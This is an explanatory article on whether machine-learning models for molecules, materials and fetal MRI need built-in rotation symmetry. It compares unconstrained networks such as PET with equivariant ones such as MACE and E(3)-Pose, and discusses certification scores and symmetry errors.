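AlphaFold 3 has no built-in invariance or equivariance to rotations and shifts. Its developers, at Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, reported in 2024 that the architecture didn't need either property and that they left them out for simplicity. They trained it on each structure in random positions and orientations. AlphaFold 3 is a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from atomic coordinates. To produce a structure, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps, using a transformer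 that works directly on the coordinates.

Joshi adds in *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance* that the simpler design is easier to scale and extends naturally to complexes of proteins with other molecules. He also explains why a model that generates structures can work with only approximate symmetry. If the network cleans up a noisy structure and its rotated copy differently, both results can still be plausible molecules. The half-cleaned structures are not physical objects, so they don't have to obey physical laws. But AlphaFold 3 changed much else at the same time, so we can't tell from its success what removing the symmetry contributed.

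### Joshi's hardware argument and the replies

Joshi's main argument is that transformers run well on graphics processors, while tensor products and messages between scattered pairs of atoms slow equivariant networks down. He says transformers train orders of magnitude faster, so on a fixed budget they can make many more passes through the data. He thinks diffusion models gain more from those passes than from exact symmetry.

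For molecular dynamics, which moves atoms step by step according to predicted forces, Joshi preferred equivariant networks. The predicted energy has to change smoothly as atoms move, and he thought equivariant features helped with this. Tim Duignan of Orbital Materials, which developed the unconstrained ORB models, replied that smoothness and equivariance are not necessarily linked. Joshi conceded that his intuition might be wrong.

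Erik Bekkers of the University of Amsterdam disputed the other half of the argument. In his laboratory's experiments, equivariant diffusion models scaled better than unconstrained ones with the same number of parameters. Joshi replied that it would be more practical to compare models given equal computation or training time. Mark Neumann, also of Orbital Materials, noted that the choice of data set can change the result. These difficulties also affect the studies of scaling exponents.

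Later results support Duignan's side. Bigi and colleagues' unconstrained networks matched leading equivariant ones in accuracy. The team also used them to find stable structures and calculate crystal vibrations, and reports that the problems caused by inexact symmetry take little effort to correct.

### Learning quantities with a direction

An energy is a single number, but many useful properties change in complicated ways when a molecule turns. Abbott and colleagues tested whether PET, the Point-Edge Transformer that Bigi and colleagues used, can learn such properties too when it trains on rotated copies. They used the same basic architecture for three kinds of target:

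- Dipole moments, along with polarisabilities, which describe how an electric field shifts a molecule's charges. The data set has 1.66 million molecular geometries.
- Shielding tensors, which determine the signals of atomic nuclei in nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). The data set has 56,085 molecules.
- Electron densities, described by coefficients of angular patterns up to degree 4, and up to degree 5 in a further test.

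They also compared PET with MACE, an equivariant network that carries tensors up to a chosen degree. To save computation, designers often set that degree below the target's and multiply lower-degree features to produce the higher-degree components. The test used gold crystals with slightly displaced atoms. The target was part of the matrix that describes the electrons' energies, and it had components up to degree 6. Each model trained on one 64-atom structure and then made predictions for 99 others.

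| Degree of the target component | MACE on the training structure | MACE on new structures |
|---|---|---|
| No higher than the degree MACE carries | Fits | Generalises |
| Higher, but within reach of products | Fits | Often no better than predicting zero |
| Beyond the reach of products | Doesn't fit | Doesn't generalise |

PET models with similar numbers of parameters learned every component, although the smallest one needed a separate output network for each.

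Products can fail when an atom has six neighbours, one in each direction along three perpendicular axes. The vectors to the neighbours add up to zero. The degree-2 tensors also cancel, because the neighbours are spread equally along all three axes, and the degree-3 tensors cancel as well. Directional information first appears at degree 4, so if a network stops at degree 3, every directional feature it could multiply is zero. If the atoms move slightly, the low-degree features become small but non-zero, and the network has to amplify them by large factors that change rapidly with the atoms' positions.

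This weakness comes from truncation rather than from equivariance itself. MACE models that carried all six degrees also generalised, even when shrunk to the size of the smallest PET. PET was 1.7 times faster than a six-degree MACE model of that size.

The unconstrained design also saved computation in other comparisons. For dipoles and polarisabilities, the second-smallest PET was faster and more accurate than MACE-MDP, an equivariant model, although MACE-MDP ran at higher numerical precision and without the fastest available software. The largest PET could handle 14 times as many atoms on one graphics processor as NequIP-L, an equivariant model of electron density.

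### How symmetry error affects predicted measurements

To measure the symmetry error, Abbott and colleagues rotate and reflect a molecule, make a prediction for each version, undo the transformation on each prediction and calculate how much the results vary.

PET's symmetry error and ordinary error both generally fell as the model grew from 2.8 million to 64.9 million parameters. For the degree-3 and degree-4 parts of the electron density, the symmetry error fell by a factor of three to four, but it was still at least half as large as the error that remains after averaging over orientations.

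Averaging several separately trained networks also reduces the symmetry error, as the theory of ensembles predicts. The error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ networks, so eight networks reduce it by a factor of about 2.8. Networks that share their first layer achieve part of this reduction with less computation.

The remaining error had little effect on most of the quantities a chemist would measure. On 7,184 molecules, the predicted infrared and Raman spectra had average match scores of 0.994 to 0.997, where 1 is perfect agreement with the quantum-mechanical reference. The few poor spectra varied with orientation more than ten times as much as the good ones, but broken symmetry apparently wasn't the main cause of the failures. Averaging over 24 orientations clearly improved the spectrum of only one of these molecules, 4-bromobenzaldehyde, raising its score from 0.89 to 0.96. The other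 failures mostly involved chemistry that was rare in the training data. Variation with orientation is therefore a useful warning that a prediction may be unreliable, even when removing the variation wouldn't correct it.

For NMR shieldings averaged over each molecule, a single large PET matched or beat an earlier ensemble of eight smaller PET networks. In simulations of liquid water, *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning* (2024) found almost no preferred direction, and averaging PET's predictions over rotations left the liquid's structure essentially unchanged.

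Electron density is the main exception. Energies calculated from the predicted density varied with orientation by about 1 meV or less, because small errors in the density nearly cancel in the energy. They don't cancel in the dipole moment, and for the most accurate models its variation with orientation was about half the total error on familiar kinds of molecules. Symmetry will therefore matter more as models become more accurate.

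### What a certification score near zero means

In the same month, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) gave PET the lowest possible score for rotation symmetry in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*. They ran 14 tests on 64 pretrained potentials, models that predict energies and forces from atomic positions. Each test checks a property that the true energy must have exactly, so it needs no quantum calculation for comparison.

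The rotation test takes a cluster of 13 atoms and turns it in eight random ways. $d_E$ is the average change in the cluster's energy, which should be zero, and $d_F$ is the average difference between the new forces and the old forces turned by the same amount. The score is

$$S = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_E}{1\ \text{meV}} - \frac{d_F}{1\ \text{meV/Å}}\right)$$

and the published figure is the mean over clusters of ten elements. The formula is very strict:

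| Energy deviation (meV) | Force deviation (meV/Å) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.0003 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.0000 |

Hänseroth and Dreßler also set a separate pass criterion for the rotation test, which requires both deviations to be below 5. A model whose deviations are both 4 would pass, even though its score rounds to zero.

Deviations of 4 and 40 have very different physical effects. At room temperature, where the thermal energy is about 26 meV, a false energy difference of 4 meV makes one orientation of the cluster about 17 percent more common than another, while a difference of 40 meV makes it nearly five times as common. A force deviation of 4 meV/Å is also smaller than the ordinary force errors of every model in the TransIP comparison, which ranged from about 7 to 32 meV/Å. A score of 0.000 means that the two deviations add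 up to at least 5.3 for every element, but it sets no upper limit, so it shows that the symmetry is inexact without showing whether the error is large enough to spoil a simulation.

The test clusters are also bare fragments of a single element, which may resemble a model's training data much less than liquid water does. This could explain why PET treats all directions almost equally in water but scores near zero here.

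Rotation is only one of the properties that a potential can get wrong:

| Model | Rotation | Mirror symmetry | Forces match energy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MPA-0 (medium) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.95 |
| NequIP-OAM-L | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.91 |
| eSEN-30M-OAM | 0.919 | 0.148 | 0.990 | 0.70 |
| PET-OAM-XL | 0.000 | 0.301 | 0.997 | 0.11 |
| ORB-v3, forces calculated from the energy | 0.000 | 0.422 | 0.823 | 0.23 |
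| ORB-v3, forces predicted directly | 0.000 | 0.079 | 0.208 | 0.02 |
| AllScAIP, forces calculated from the energy | 0.000 | – | 0.504 | 0.03 |

The overall score is a geometric mean, so one very low result can lower it sharply. If one test scores the minimum of $10^{-12}$ and the other 13 are perfect, the overall score is only 0.14. PET-OAM-XL would score 0.75 with an ordinary average.

A potential with built-in rotation symmetry can still be unreliable. Hänseroth and Dreßler retrained a small MACE model on 572 calculations for molybdenum disulfide with missing sulfur atoms. The version in which all the weights could change had the lowest force error of three retrained versions, and its rotation symmetry remained exact. But its overall score fell from 0.91 to 0.04. When it was used to simulate a related sulfur crystal at 300 kelvin, the crystal heated to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps,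 and the simulation failed at step 140.

Ananth and Yue (2026) prove in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* that low average errors can hide such problems. A potential can be accurate on typical arrangements of atoms but have a false low-energy region elsewhere, where a simulation gets trapped. With many atoms, the average error can be extremely small even though almost all the arrangements the simulation samples are wrong. Under certain assumptions, models that respect every symmetry can fail in a similar way. These results describe worst cases and don't show that any particular potential fails.

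### Tracking a fetal head during a scan

Doctors examine the fetal brain with stacks of two-dimensional MRI slices. Movement between slices leaves gaps and odd angles, which can lead to missed or wrong diagnoses (Ouyang, *Why teaching AI about symmetry could make prenatal diagnosis more reliable*, 2026). Muthukrishnan, Gagoski and colleagues developed E(3)-Pose to correct for this movement (*Equivariant Symmetry-Aware Head Pose Estimation for Fetal MRI*, 2025). The scanner takes a quick, coarse three-dimensional image before each slice, and E(3)-Pose works out the position and orientation of the head in 0.3 seconds. The scanner then adjusts the next slice.

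The part of the network that finds the orientation is equivariant to rotations and reflections. At low resolution, the left and right halves of a fetal head look almost the same. If the input is symmetric, the output must be symmetric too, so an ordinary equivariant network can't output an arrow from left to right, because a reflection would reverse it. Muthukrishnan and colleagues use a pseudovector, which behaves like a cross product and reverses its sign once more under any reflection. The two reversals cancel, so the reflection leaves the arrow unchanged. The program then picks whichever of the two directions gives a right-handed set of axes.

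They trained one version on research scans from Boston Children's Hospital, with 114 participants in the training set, and another on the public dHCP collection, with 148. The clinical tests used scans of 60 fetuses at 18 to 23 weeks, and 1,210 of the quick "navigator" images from nine volunteers. The table shows the average rotation error in degrees. All the methods that learn to predict orientation trained on the Boston scans:

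| Method | Approach | Young fetuses | Navigator images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireANTs | Aligns the scan with a template | 17.3 | 44.6 |
| EquiTrack | Aligns with a template, using an equivariant network | 18.9 | 44.7 |
| Fetal-Align | Locates the brain and eyes | 10.3 | 56.2 |
| 3DPose-Net | Predicts the orientation directly | 39.2 | 65.0 |
| 6DRep | Predicts the orientation directly | 14.1 | 38.8 |
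| RbR | Predicts the orientation directly | 11.2 | 22.6 |
| E(3)-Pose with ordinary convolutions | Predicts the orientation directly | 10.3 | 18.0 |
| E(3)-Pose | Predicts the orientation directly | 9.1 | 9.4 |

EquiTrack's large errors show that an equivariant network isn't enough by itself. The clearest evidence for built-in rotation symmetry comes from comparing the last two rows. The gap between them was much wider after training on dHCP, whose cleaner images look less like clinical ones. The version with ordinary convolutions then had errors of 53.3 degrees on young fetuses and 80.2 on navigator images, compared with 12.1 and 13.9 for E(3)-Pose. Augmenting the training scans with random rotations didn't close the gap. The navigator images came from only nine volunteers, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

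E(3)-Pose needed augmentation for a different reason. Each diagnostic slice leaves a dark band in the next navigator image, and no symmetry built into the network can correct for these bands. Without simulated bands in the training data, the error on navigator images rose from 9.4 to 16.2 degrees for the Boston version and from 13.9 to 31.9 degrees for the dHCP version.

The built-in left-right symmetry can also be wrong for some patients, because a large abnormality on one side of the brain breaks it. Muthukrishnan and colleagues suggest that a variant without this assumption may work better for these patients. In simulations with recorded fetal movements, E(3)-Pose reduced both gaps and tilted slices. The team has since used it to steer real scans but has not yet tested in a larger group whether the images improve diagnosis.

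### Where exact symmetry is worth paying for

Among these systems, the best case for exact symmetry is a simulation of a crystal whose cell can change shape. In one of the certification tests, mirror symmetry forces a particular sideways stress on the cell to be zero. If a model predicts even a small stress there, that stress pushes the cell's angles in the same direction at every step, and they slowly drift from their correct values. Random errors would partly cancel over time. eSEN and several other models with high rotation scores fail this test. Averaging the stress over the crystal and its inverted copy removes the error completely but requires a second pass through the network.

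Long simulations also need care to keep the forces consistent with the energy, because a mismatch makes the total energy drift. This choice is separate from rotation symmetry. PET-OAM-XL calculates its forces from the energy and scores 0.997 on the test of this consistency, but it scores zero for rotations.

PET's symmetry errors had little effect on results for liquids, spectra and molecule-averaged NMR shieldings. *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning* shows that if a preferred direction does appear in a simulation of a liquid, randomly rotating the system during the run removes its effects. Symmetry errors seem to matter even less in generating molecular structures, since any orientation of the structure is acceptable.

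The fetal scanner doesn't need exact symmetry either, because a symmetry error of a fraction of a degree would hardly matter next to an average error of 9 degrees. Building in the symmetry helped because it let a network trained on fewer than 150 people work on scans unlike its training scans.
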